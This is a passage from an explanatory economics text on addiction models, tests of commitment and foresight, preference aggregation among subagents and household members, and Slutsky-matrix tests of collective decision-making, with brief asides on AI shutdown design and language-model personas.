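where $U_t$ is utility in period $t$, $\gamma$ is the ordinary discount factor, and $b$ is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If $b$ is 0.9 and a period is a month, all later months count for a tenth less than this one, which leads to the same kind of reversals as hyperbolic discounting.

An analyst who uses this model infers that the smoker's long-run preferences favour smoking less. The optimal tax has to cover some of the harm that smokers do to themselves. For smokers who know about their bias, Gruber and Köszegi derive

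$$\tau = \frac{1-(1-d)\gamma(1+\lambda)}{1-(1-d)\gamma\big(1+(1-b)\lambda\big)}\,(1-b)\,H_S$$

Here $d$ is the share of the stock that fades each month, $\lambda$ is how much smoking rises with the stock, and $H_S$ is the future harm from one pack. They put that harm at \$30.45, based on an average loss of 6.1 years of life valued at about \$99,000 each. With $b = 0.9$, smokers ignore a tenth of it, or \$3.05. With $\gamma = 1$, $d = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, the fraction in the formula is 0.56, so the tax is \$1.70. The tax is less than \$3.05 because these smokers already limit their smoking to make things easier for their later selves. For the values that fit how fast smoking adjusted to past taxes, the tax was at least about a dollar a pack, compared with an average American cigarette tax of 65 cents at the time.

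This calculation gives priority to the person's long-run preferences. The case for some tax doesn't depend on that choice, because Gruber and Köszegi show that a small tax benefits the person at every moment, even as judged by their biased preferences at that moment. Today's self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, and gains because all the later selves smoke less too.

Smokers' predictions suggest that some of them don't foresee their bias. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of those had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that these optimistic forecasts came from consistent planners who were still learning about addiction, because American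 smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months on average and would have had to learn very slowly.

### Selves that bargain

Schelling's warm boy and cold boy wanted different things and took turns in control. In this kind of model, as Becker and Murphy describe it, an abstaining personality uses its time in control to weaken the addicted one, for example by joining Alcoholics Anonymous. The two selves are never in control at the same time, so they can't negotiate directly, and each can only act first and leave the other to respond.

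The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that such selves might still reach a bargain, because people treat today's choice as a precedent for similar choices later. If I drink tonight, I have reason to expect that I will drink on similar nights.

For example, suppose a drink gives pleasure worth 2.5 immediately and discomfort worth 4 the next morning. The person multiplies the value of anything $t$ steps away by $1/(1+t)$, and each day has two steps. Tonight's drink is worth 2.5 − 4/2 = +0.5, so the person drinks. Seen from tonight, the next four evenings' drinks are worth −0.17, −0.17, −0.14 and −0.12. If tonight's choice sets the pattern for all five evenings, drinking is worth −0.10 in total, and the person refuses. The bargain depends on hyperbolic discounting. An exponential discounter would give every evening's drink the same sign, so adding the evenings together could not change the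 decision.

The bargain is fragile because a self that can call tonight an exception can drink without setting a precedent. A clear rule like "never on weekdays" is therefore easier to keep than a vague one like "not too much".

An analyst using this model infers at least two sets of wants and the relative power of each. In Ainslie's version, those wants may differ only because of discounting. The usual advice is to make commitments easier to enforce. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that private markets can do this. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a remedy to people who wanted to escape their commitment for an evening. A contract with oneself is also hard to enforce, since a court can't easily check whether somebody smoked.

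### Announced tax rises

The five models make different predictions about three kinds of evidence:

| Model | Smoking after a tax rise is announced but before it starts | Effect of a tax on smokers' well-being | Demand for a penalty on one's own smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Falls | Negative, apart from what the revenue buys | None |
| Random error, with nothing carried over between days | Unchanged | Positive if smokers get the revenue back | Some, if people know about their errors |
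| Cue-triggered mistakes | Falls in the cold mode | Can be negative | Some |
| Present bias | Falls if the good is addictive enough | Positive for a moderate tax | Some if people foresee their bias, otherwise none |
| Bargaining selves | Depends on who is in charge | Differs between selves | Some from the abstaining self, though the using self may refuse |

Economists had tested the first prediction by asking whether people smoke less when prices are going to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi found that states had passed only 8 of 160 tax changes that far in advance, so smokers could hardly have known about the others. They looked instead at the months between when a tax change passed and when it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months because people stocked up. In California, sales went from 6.7 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.7 in December, just before the tax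 rose by 25 cents.

To measure smoking itself, they used American birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which recorded how much mothers smoked. Mothers, including non-smokers, averaged 1.92 cigarettes a day. An announced tax rise of one dollar reduced this average by 0.34 cigarettes, or about 18%, before the tax took effect. The estimate was 2.4 times its standard error.

That result counts against any model in which people consider only the present, including the simple model of random error. It does not favour rational addiction over present bias, because both predict the response. In principle, comparing responses to taxes in the near and more distant future could distinguish the two, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise to do so.

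Even the evidence of foresight now looks weaker. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023), in *Price Isn't Everything*, studied 150 state tax changes between 1989 and 2009 with the same kind of birth records. Newspaper coverage of cigarettes, anti-smoking spending and restrictions on where people could smoke tended to increase around a tax change. Before adjusting for these factors, an announced rise of one dollar appeared to reduce smoking by about 8% before it took effect. After adjusting for them and for political donations by tobacco companies, the estimate fell to 3%, with a standard error of 2 points. The estimated effect of taxes already in force also fell by about half. Rees-Jones and Rozema stress that their results don't rule out foresight, but the response to announced taxes no longer clearly rules out short-sighted smokers.

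Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan tested the second prediction in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005). They matched cigarette taxes to surveys of reported happiness in the United States and Canada, and found that higher taxes increased happiness among people who were likely to smoke. This fits present bias well and counts against rational addiction, under which a smoker gains nothing from a higher price as such. However, we can't tell from the surveys whether the price itself was responsible, and Rees-Jones and Rozema's findings suggest that smoking bans and campaigns may have contributed.

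### Paying to be stopped

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman studied 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. They offered a randomly chosen group a savings account whose balance would go to charity unless the smoker passed a urine test six months later. Only 11% of that group opened one. The offer raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. If the whole effect came from the people who signed up, their chance of passing rose by about 27 percentage points.

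Such an account, like a Christmas club, is of no use to a consistent planner. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish aids that make going without cigarettes less unpleasant, which a consistent smoker might buy, from devices that only make smoking worse. The account is the second kind, so even an 11% take-up is evidence against the rational addiction model for those who signed up.

The other 89% are harder to interpret, because their refusals could reflect a lack of conflict, naivety or a veto by the using self. These smokers may also have been short of cash or distrusted the bank. Offering the same contract both during a craving and at a calm moment would be one way to test for a veto. More sign-ups at the calm moment would favour competing selves or a hot mode over naivety, since a naive smoker expects to manage without the contract at either time.

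Frank Schilbach found much higher demand for commitment in *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019), a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai. He paid a randomly chosen group for being sober when they visited his office, which increased daytime sobriety and raised savings by about 60%. More than half of the participants were willing to give up money to receive payments that depended on being sober. This is hard to reconcile with rational addiction and counts against full naivety. Cue-triggered mistakes, sophisticated present bias and an abstaining self all predict such demand, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. The drivers may have been more willing to commit than the Philippine smokers partly because they risked losing a payment rather than their own savings.

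Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used a similar approach in *Digital Addiction* (2022), with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Temporary payments for using social media less had effects that outlasted the payments, which suggests that use is habit-forming. People also used their phones substantially less when they could limit their own future screen time, an option a consistent planner would not need. Participants seemed to pay little attention to how habits form, although the central assumption of rational addiction is that people foresee this. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They reach that figure by treating each participant as one person with a self-control problem. If the self that uses the phone were a separate agent with its own preferences, some of that use would not be an error.

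### Responding to incentives and reasons

Many addicts can adjust their use when circumstances change, and Becker and Murphy treat this as evidence of rational choice. They cite a study in which small changes in taxes on spirits had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers. They also cite an estimate that what people had learned about the risks of smoking lowered cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. People whose use was entirely compulsive would not respond in these ways.

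But a person with conflicting preferences can still respond to incentives. A craving self that values a drink at +2.94 accepts less often when the price rises, and the person in Bernheim and Rangel's cold mode responds to prices as any other consumer does. Bernheim and Rangel list responsiveness to incentives among eight facts that a theory of addiction must explain, alongside failed attempts to quit and the use of commitments. Gruber and Köszegi similarly argue that foresight does not imply that a person will later follow the plan they make now.

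Other patterns are more useful for choosing between the models. Reminding an addict during a craving of consequences they already know about makes them less likely to use, at least for a while. A fully rational planner would already have taken those consequences into account, so the reminder's effect supports a theory based on attention.

Becker and Murphy suggest that educated people smoke less partly because they are more patient. But Bernheim and Rangel report that educated smokers are much more likely to succeed in quitting, even though they are hardly more likely to want to quit or to try. If patience were the main difference, educated smokers should also be more likely to want to quit and to try. The pattern fits better with a difference in people's ability to carry out a plan.

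American soldiers who became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam are a harder case, because two of the models can explain their recovery. Most stopped after returning home, and they relapsed much less often than other young male addicts. Bernheim and Rangel think this was because home had few of the cues that the veterans had learned to associate with the drug. Becker and Murphy attribute the drug use to the stress of war, which ended when the soldiers left. In their account, the veterans who stayed addicted were those whose stock of past use had passed the threshold. Coming home removed both the stress and the cues, so the veterans' recovery can't show which mattered. A study that moved addicts to a new place without reducing their stress would be a better test.

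## When a coalition can be described as one agent: weights, vetoes and bargaining

Some coalitions behave exactly like one agent. For a single choice, Peysakhovich's dieter picks the snack with the highest value of $r_2 + \psi r_1$, a weighted sum of the two systems' rewards. An analyst who fitted one reward function to such choices would predict them as well as an analyst who knew about both systems. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the conditions under which the members of a group combine in this way.

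### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum follows from three assumptions. They concern lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

- Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- The group also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
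- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. This is the Pareto principle.

The group's utility function must then have the form

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x) + c$$

where $u_i$ is member $i$'s utility, $c$ is a constant, and the weights $w_i$ are never negative and not all zero. Suppose the drinker and their partner are deciding how to spend an evening together.

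| Option | Drinker's utility | Partner's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Cinema | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Home | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights, the couple go to the cinema. They go to the pub if the drinker's weight is above 0.64, and stay at home if it is below 0.33. An analyst could recover the couple's joint utility from enough choices, but couldn't work out each partner's tastes from it, because two partners who both valued the options at 5, 6.5 and 5 would make the same choices. Economists who estimate such weights in real households therefore need further data or assumptions.

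The assumption about the group is the most doubtful of the three. Suppose the cinema is closed. With equal weights, the pub and home are each worth 5, and so is tossing a coin between them. The couple might well prefer the coin toss because it is fair, but no expected-utility maximiser can prefer a toss to both of its outcomes. If the drinker's weight rises to 0.51, maximising the weighted sum means going to the pub every time.

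Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that every member can rank any two lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, each person has a set of utility functions and ranks two lotteries only when all the functions in the set agree. Suppose the partner prefers the cinema to the pub, but the drinker can't decide. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, yet neither of them thinks the pub is at least as good as the cinema. Kurata and Nakamura require the group to respect this kind of agreement too.

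They prove that the group's set must then contain a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions, provided that all those functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way. If all the members are undecided between the same utility functions, a group that respects both kinds of agreement is also undecided between them, and fitting a single utility function would hide this.

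### Arrow's theorem and a three-party cycle

Harsanyi's sum uses how strongly each member prefers one option to another. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns groups that use only their members' rankings. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a complete group ranking without cycles, whatever the members' rankings are;
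- put X above Y whenever every member does;
- decide between X and Y using only how members rank those two options;
- avoid making one member a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails to avoid cycles. Suppose three friends rank the same three evenings:

| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Pub | Cinema | Home |
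| Ben | Cinema | Home | Pub |
| Cara | Home | Pub | Cinema |

Ann and Cara prefer the pub to the cinema, Ann and Ben prefer the cinema to home, and Ben and Cara prefer home to the pub. Each of the three friends has a consistent ranking, but their majority preference is circular. No utility function can describe it, since the pub would have to be worth more than the cinema, the cinema more than home, and home more than the pub.

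If the friends hold ten votes on each pair of options, a model of three voters predicts all 30 results. A Boltzmann model of one agent fits best when the options have equal value, which makes each vote a coin toss and gives the 30 results a probability of about one in a billion. Like the one-agent model of the flatmates' account, it implies an indifference that no member has.

The cycle also makes the group exploitable. If a majority would pay £1 from a shared kitty for each switch it prefers, someone could sell the group the cinema in place of home, then the pub in place of the cinema, then home in place of the pub. The group would then be back at its original option with £3 less in the kitty.

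### Vetoes and the pizza committee

A group can avoid such cycles by requiring everyone's consent to any change. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considers a committee that has to agree on a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of whether the other topping is included. Each can veto a swap that makes them worse off.

A committee that starts with a plain cheese pizza will accept adding either pepperoni or mushroom, and from either of those it will accept a pizza with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks one topping above the other nor treats them as equal. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth freely. No series of swaps can leave the committee worse off than when it started, because every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

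The committee's choices are also path-dependent. It ends up with pepperoni or mushroom, whichever somebody offers first. An analyst who saw only what the committee ate could infer opposite tastes for the same two people. Wentworth gives financial markets as a larger example. Traders' wealth depends on past trades, so a market may hold different assets on two occasions when prices are the same.

Suppose an analyst sees the committee refuse 20 offers of mushroom for pepperoni and 20 of pepperoni for mushroom. A Boltzmann model of one agent assigns the toppings equal value and gives the 40 refusals a probability of about one in a trillion. If the analyst adds a bonus of 5 for keeping whatever the agent already has, that probability rises to 76% at a precision of 1.

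The single-agent fit would therefore show indifference between toppings and a strong attachment to the status quo, although neither member has either trait. A helper who trusted the fit might think switching the topping is harmless, since the two seem equally good, but each switch would deprive somebody of their favourite.

Offering a small improvement could help to distinguish the committee from a single agent with a bonus of 5 for keeping what it has. If somebody offers a slightly fresher pepperoni pizza, the committee accepts because nobody loses, but the single agent would usually refuse unless the freshness was worth more than 5.

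Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizza committee. He sees this as theoretical support for the idea that people consist of many subagents who negotiate. The support is weak, because the theorem shows only that a committee could have such preferences. A single person who kept what they had because they lacked the information to compare two options could have the same preferences.

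### A contract between the members

Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that a committee with vetoes does waste opportunities, and that its members have a reason to turn it into a single agent. In their example, there are five pizzas, and the committee members, John and David, accept a new pizza only if both prefer it.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
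|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If a utility function treated disagreement as a tie, anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, which is impossible because pepperoni must have a higher utility than mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. The original four pizzas are a milder case, because utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2 would fit if the committee declined swaps between pizzas of equal utility.

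Suppose that on 100 evenings John and David have mushroom and somebody offers to swap it for anchovy. On another 100 they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. John vetoes every swap of the first kind and David every swap of the second, so they eat mushroom on 100 evenings and anchovy on 100. If they signed a contract giving up those vetoes, they would eat anchovy on 100 evenings and pepperoni on 100. John's total utility would rise from 300 to 400 and David's from 400 to 500.

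The contract needs adjusting when the offers are unbalanced. With 50 evenings of the first kind and 150 of the second, giving up both vetoes would raise John's total from 250 to 500 but lower David's from 500 to 450, so David would refuse to sign. Suppose instead that John always gives up his veto, but a random draw at the signing gives David only a one-in-three chance of losing his. On average, they then have the same number of anchovy evenings as before, pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other 50, and each gains 50 units.

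If the pair drop both vetoes, they rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. One utility function then describes them, though neither member has this ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to keep making such agreements until it behaves like a single maximiser.

They also list weaknesses in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan ahead when they sign the contract. The two must agree about which offers are likely, or no draw may satisfy both. The agreement has to bind them, because whoever loses the draw would like to cancel it. A couple might manage this, but selves that take turns, like Schelling's warm boy and cold boy, could not. The contract also doesn't help with a single irreversible choice, because no later swaps can compensate the loser.

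The dispute matters in practice because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that would let people shut them down. Thornley objected that the waste comes from considering one swap at a time. Suppose an agent has mushroom pizza and can get pepperoni only by first swapping for anchovy. If it looks ahead, it can make both swaps because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, without ranking anchovy against either. If it can't look ahead, it never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

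*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this objection with theorems and rejects the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent follow a plan that is worse by its own standards. A narrower form of Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds. A designer who looks ahead, or a process such as evolution, might still give complete preferences to an agent that only considers one swap at a time.

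### Weights that move with the evidence

Harsanyi assumes that the members agree about the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who differ in their beliefs as well as their preferences and must choose a policy for a machine that will act for both. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

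He proves that such a policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also change the weights as observations come in. If party $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gave probability $P_i(o)$ to the observation $o$, the new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(o)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but it sets how much weight each party's preferences get. When both parties gave the observation the same probability, the weights don't change. Harsanyi's fixed sum is therefore the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs.

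In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Suppose they start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

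and Bob's falls to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so Alice gets it all. If the cake had looked green, Bob would have got it.

The policy works like a bet that both would accept. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, compared with 20 from always sharing. With fixed weights, the robot would always halve the cake if Alice's weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and would always give one person everything if it were outside that range. Critch proves that every fixed-weight policy is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

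A reward function that depended only on who got the cake could not explain the robot's behaviour. The analyst could predict the behaviour perfectly by adding the cake's colour to the reward, but would then report that the robot likes Alice to eat red cakes. A multi-intention method might find two intentions with a switch between them, although what the parties want never changes.

With more observations, the weights would drift towards whoever predicted better. If Alice and Bob kept the same odds for a second cake and it also looked red, Alice's weight would rise to 0.99, but if it looked green, both weights would return to 0.5. An analyst who assumed a single agent might mistake these shifts in weight for changes of taste.

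The theorem describes what an optimal agreement must do, but real couples or governments may not do it. Critch assumes that the parties stick to the policy, and that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, though they might have reasons to lie about those beliefs. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that serves only one party can be Pareto optimal.

### Towards a theory of composite agents

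A more general theory would explain when parts form a whole that is itself an agent. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes and take the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

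The weights $\beta_i$ sum to 1, and $Z$ normalizes the probabilities. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so the coalition follows the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 1 and this Harsanyi-style sum as its utility.

The alternative is linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities and amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide each time. Under linear pooling with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the drinker's planner and craving self together accepted 32% of drinks. Logarithmic pooling with the same weights would give 24%.

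Lee and colleagues then ask whether joining can make every member better off, judging the combined distribution by each member's own utility. They prove that it can't under linear pooling, or with only two outcomes. Logarithmic pooling over three or more outcomes makes it possible. Suppose one person gives the cinema a probability of 90%, the pub 8% and home 2%, and another gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives the cinema 91.8% and the pub and home 4.1% each. Both people gain about 0.016 units, because the pool shifts some probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favour.

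Other results limit what an analyst can learn about subagents from the whole. Any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of different subagents. Many different pairs of subagents would therefore produce the drinker's 32% acceptance rate, as with the two-system models. A person can also gain from joining a group while one of their own subagents loses, so checking that each person benefits doesn't show that every subagent does. Some agents can't form a group that benefits all of them, whatever the weights.

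These are theorems about distributions, and they assume that an agent wants whatever it makes probable. This assumption suits a language model better than it suits someone who drinks and regrets it, because training rewards the model for giving high probability to text. Lee and colleagues also use the theory to explain why strengthening a benevolent persona in a language model might strengthen an opposed one, but they say they haven't identified such personas inside any actual model.

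Richard Ngo proposes a wider, "scale-free" theory that would apply equally to parts of a person, people, companies and countries. He suggests that members should bargain over how to make decisions, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. A good procedure would give each member a reason to be honest, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. Ngo proposes markets to combine the members' predictions, auctions to choose their actions and votes to settle their values. He conjectures that ideal bargainers would often arrive at something like this, but hasn't proved it.

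In *Hierarchical agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a similar theory but proves no theorems. He wants the same mathematics to describe a company and its employees, while allowing the company to have beliefs of its own and goals about its employees, such as making them more loyal. He also wants it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. For now, he treats a group as an agent if that helps explain and predict what it does. The couple who maximise a weighted sum pass this test, but the three friends fail it because a single-agent model predicts their votes no better than a coin toss.

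## Households: one set of preferences or several

The couple choosing between the pub, the cinema and home behaved like one agent because each partner's weight in their joint objective stayed the same. In a real household, the weights may depend on who earns the money, what things cost and how well each partner would manage alone. Economists have looked for signs of this in spending records. This is hard because the records usually show what a household bought but not who consumed it (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006, *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*).

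### Two defences of the unitary model

The unitary model assumes that a household maximises a single utility function within its joint budget. Paul Samuelson defended this assumption in 1956 by supposing that family members reach a consensus about how much each person's needs count, then divide their income accordingly. A family that agreed in this way would behave like one consumer, but Samuelson did not explain how its members would reach that consensus.

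Gary Becker argued that a household can be treated as having one set of preferences if just one member is generous. Suppose the head of a household earns £70, another member earns £30, and the head wants them to have equal amounts. The head hands over £20, leaving each with £50. If the head earned £60 and the other member £40, the head would hand over £10, and each would still have £50. The head's preferences therefore determine the outcome, however the earnings are divided. Under Becker's "rotten kid theorem", even a selfish child has a reason to raise the family's total income, because the head's gifts will adjust.

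The argument fails once the head stops giving. If the other member earns £60 and the head £40, the head would like £10 back but can't take it. Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues (2010) note in *Are Children Decision-Makers Within the Household?* that the theorem also depends on many other restrictive assumptions.

### The collective model

In 1988, Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a model in which each member has their own preferences. The collective model doesn't specify how members reach a decision. It assumes only that the outcome is Pareto optimal, which economists in this field usually call efficient. A household with $k$ deciding members then acts as if it were solving

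$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mu_i(p,m,z)\,U_i(x) \quad\text{subject to the cost of } x \text{ at prices } p \text{ being at most } m$$

Here $x$ lists what each member consumes and what they share, $m$ is the household's total spending, and $U_i$ is member $i$'s utility, which may depend on what happens to the others. The Pareto weights $\mu_i$ sum to 1. The list $z$ contains distribution factors, which influence the decision without changing anyone's tastes or the household's budget. Examples include divorce law and each partner's share of a given income.

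If the weights on each member's utility never changed, the household would maximise a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi, and would satisfy the unitary model. Bargaining models explain why the weights might change. In the Nash bargaining model, a couple maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement, so a partner whose prospects outside the marriage improve can expect a better deal within it.

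An analyst who uses a unitary model, which assigns a household one set of preferences, can badly misjudge the effect of a transfer to one spouse. Suppose one spouse is a drinker who brings home £1,200 a month, the other brings home £800, and each decides how to spend their own pay. The drinker spends 30% of their pay on drink and the other spouse 5%, so together they spend £400, or 20% of the household budget. If their pay has always risen and fallen in proportion, that share has always been 20%, and the unitary model fits their past spending perfectly. Its forecasts become wrong as soon as a policy changes who receives the money.

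| Policy | Change in the drinks bill forecast by the unitary fit | Change in the collective model |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the partner £200 | +£40 | +£10 |
| Pay the drinker £200 | +£40 | +£60 |
| Take £200 from the drinker and pay it to the partner | None | −£50 |

### Tests of income pooling

The unitary model implies income pooling, which means that what a household buys depends on its total income, not on who receives it. According to Bourguignon and colleagues, the first studies to test this prediction all rejected it. But data on earnings make for a poor test, because someone who works longer hours earns a larger share of the household's income and may also need more lunches and work clothes.

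Later studies examined money that depended less on anyone's choices. Bourguignon and colleagues describe a South African reform that extended pensions to a large black population that previously had none. Esther Duflo found that the effect on children's health depended heavily on whether the pensioner was a man or a woman. In areas of Indonesia where each spouse kept control of the wealth they brought to the marriage, the division of that wealth predicted children's health, even after researchers controlled for current wealth and income.

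The best-known test uses a British reform of the late 1970s, which moved a substantial child allowance from fathers to mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found that families with children then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. The reform resembles the last row of the table, where the unitary model predicts no change.

However, Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that relative spending on women's clothing also rose among childless couples, who received no child allowance. The cause could therefore have been fashion, prices or women's changing circumstances. She considered several explanations and could not rule out either bargaining or pooling. An analysis published in 2008 covered a wider range of goods, found no similar shift among childless couples and again rejected pooling. Research on later changes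 in the benefit's level found that, at the margin, parents spent the money on goods for adults, which makes the earlier results harder to interpret.

*Testing the Income Pooling Hypothesis* (Beznoska, 2023) used official survey data on couples in Germany and broadly rejected perfect income pooling. The analysis allowed for the possibility that the partners' shares of income depended on their other choices.

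Even a household that passes the test may not be a single agent. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, describe couples who don't cooperate, where each partner spends their own income as they like. If both contribute to shared goods such as heating, moving £10 from one to the other may not change what the couple buys, because the first contributes £10 less and the second £10 more.

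### The trace in price responses

Changes in the weights should also affect how a household responds to prices. For a single consumer who buys an amount $x_i$ of each good, economists summarise these responses in the Slutsky matrix:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j} + x_j\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial m}$$

The first term is the change in purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises. The second adds the effect of giving the consumer just enough money to still afford their old purchases. The sum is the compensated price effect, which shows how the consumer substitutes between goods when they are neither richer nor poorer.

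This matrix is symmetric for anyone who maximises a utility function. Let $e(p,u)$ be the least the consumer can spend to reach utility $u$. A small rise in the price of wine raises this minimum by the price rise times the quantity of wine bought, so compensated demand for wine is the derivative of $e$ with respect to the price of wine. Each entry $S_{ij}$ is then a second derivative of $e$, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Adding a penny to the price of wine must therefore change compensated demand for tea by as much as adding a penny to the price of tea changes compensated demand for wine.

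In a collective household, a price change also alters the weights. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the household's demand for given weights, the chain rule gives

$$S_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + \sum_{l=1}^{k-1} \frac{\partial \tilde{x}_i}{\partial \mu_l}\left(\frac{\partial \mu_l}{\partial p_j} + x_j\,\frac{\partial \mu_l}{\partial m}\right)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the compensated price effects with the weights held fixed. It is symmetric because a household with fixed weights behaves like one consumer. In the sum, the first factor measures how purchases of good $i$ respond to weight $l$, and the bracket measures how that weight responds to a compensated rise in the price of good $j$. The sum has $k-1$ terms because the weights add up to 1, so the others determine the last one.

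For example, suppose the drinker grows food for sale and the partner makes clothes. Hotz, Peet and Thomas (2010), in *Decision-making by households*, describe how a higher price for one person's product can strengthen that person's position, because they could do better elsewhere. Let dearer clothes shift two percentage points of weight to the partner, and dearer food shift two points to the drinker. Each point that moves to the partner changes the household's purchases by −5 units of drink, +2 of food and +3 of clothing. The price changes then have these effects on top of ordinary substitution:

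| Purchases of | When drink gets dearer | When food gets dearer | When clothing gets dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Food | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Clothing | 0 | −6 | +6 |

These effects aren't symmetric, since a higher price for clothing lowers purchases of drink but a higher price for drink doesn't affect purchases of clothing. They are still highly constrained. Every column of the table is a multiple of (−5, 2, 3), because purchases shift in the same proportions whichever price changes the weight. The table therefore has rank 1, where the rank is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built. A third decider would add a second weight and a second pattern, so the rank could be 2. Browning and Chiappori (1998) prove the general result in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*: the Slutsky matrix of an efficient household with $k$ deciders is the sum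 of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank at most $k-1$.

The analyst observes only the total and can't separate the two parts. But flipping the rows and columns of $S$ leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, so subtracting the flipped matrix removes it:

$$M = S - S^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(M) \le 2(k-1)$$

If $M$ is zero, the household's behavior is consistent with that of a single consumer. If its rank is 2, the household has at least two deciders, and if its rank is 4, at least three. According to Dauphin and colleagues, the condition can fail only if the data cover more than $2k$ goods, which means at least five for a couple and seven for a family of three.

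The rank gives only a minimum number of decision-makers. It misses a member whose weight in the household's decisions is large but constant, or whose tastes match another member's, and it can miss one if prices always move two members' weights together. It also doesn't show which members are decision-makers unless the minimum equals the number of people in the household.

Distribution factors must satisfy a similar condition. A couple has one independent weight, so if a pension and an inheritance both act only through that weight, their effects on all goods must be proportional. If the pension lowers spending on drink by twice as much as it raises spending on clothes, the inheritance must do the same.

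### Canada, Britain and Java

Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, which suggests that the problem was treating two people as one rather than consumer theory itself. They also rejected income pooling for couples, but didn't reject any restriction of the collective model.

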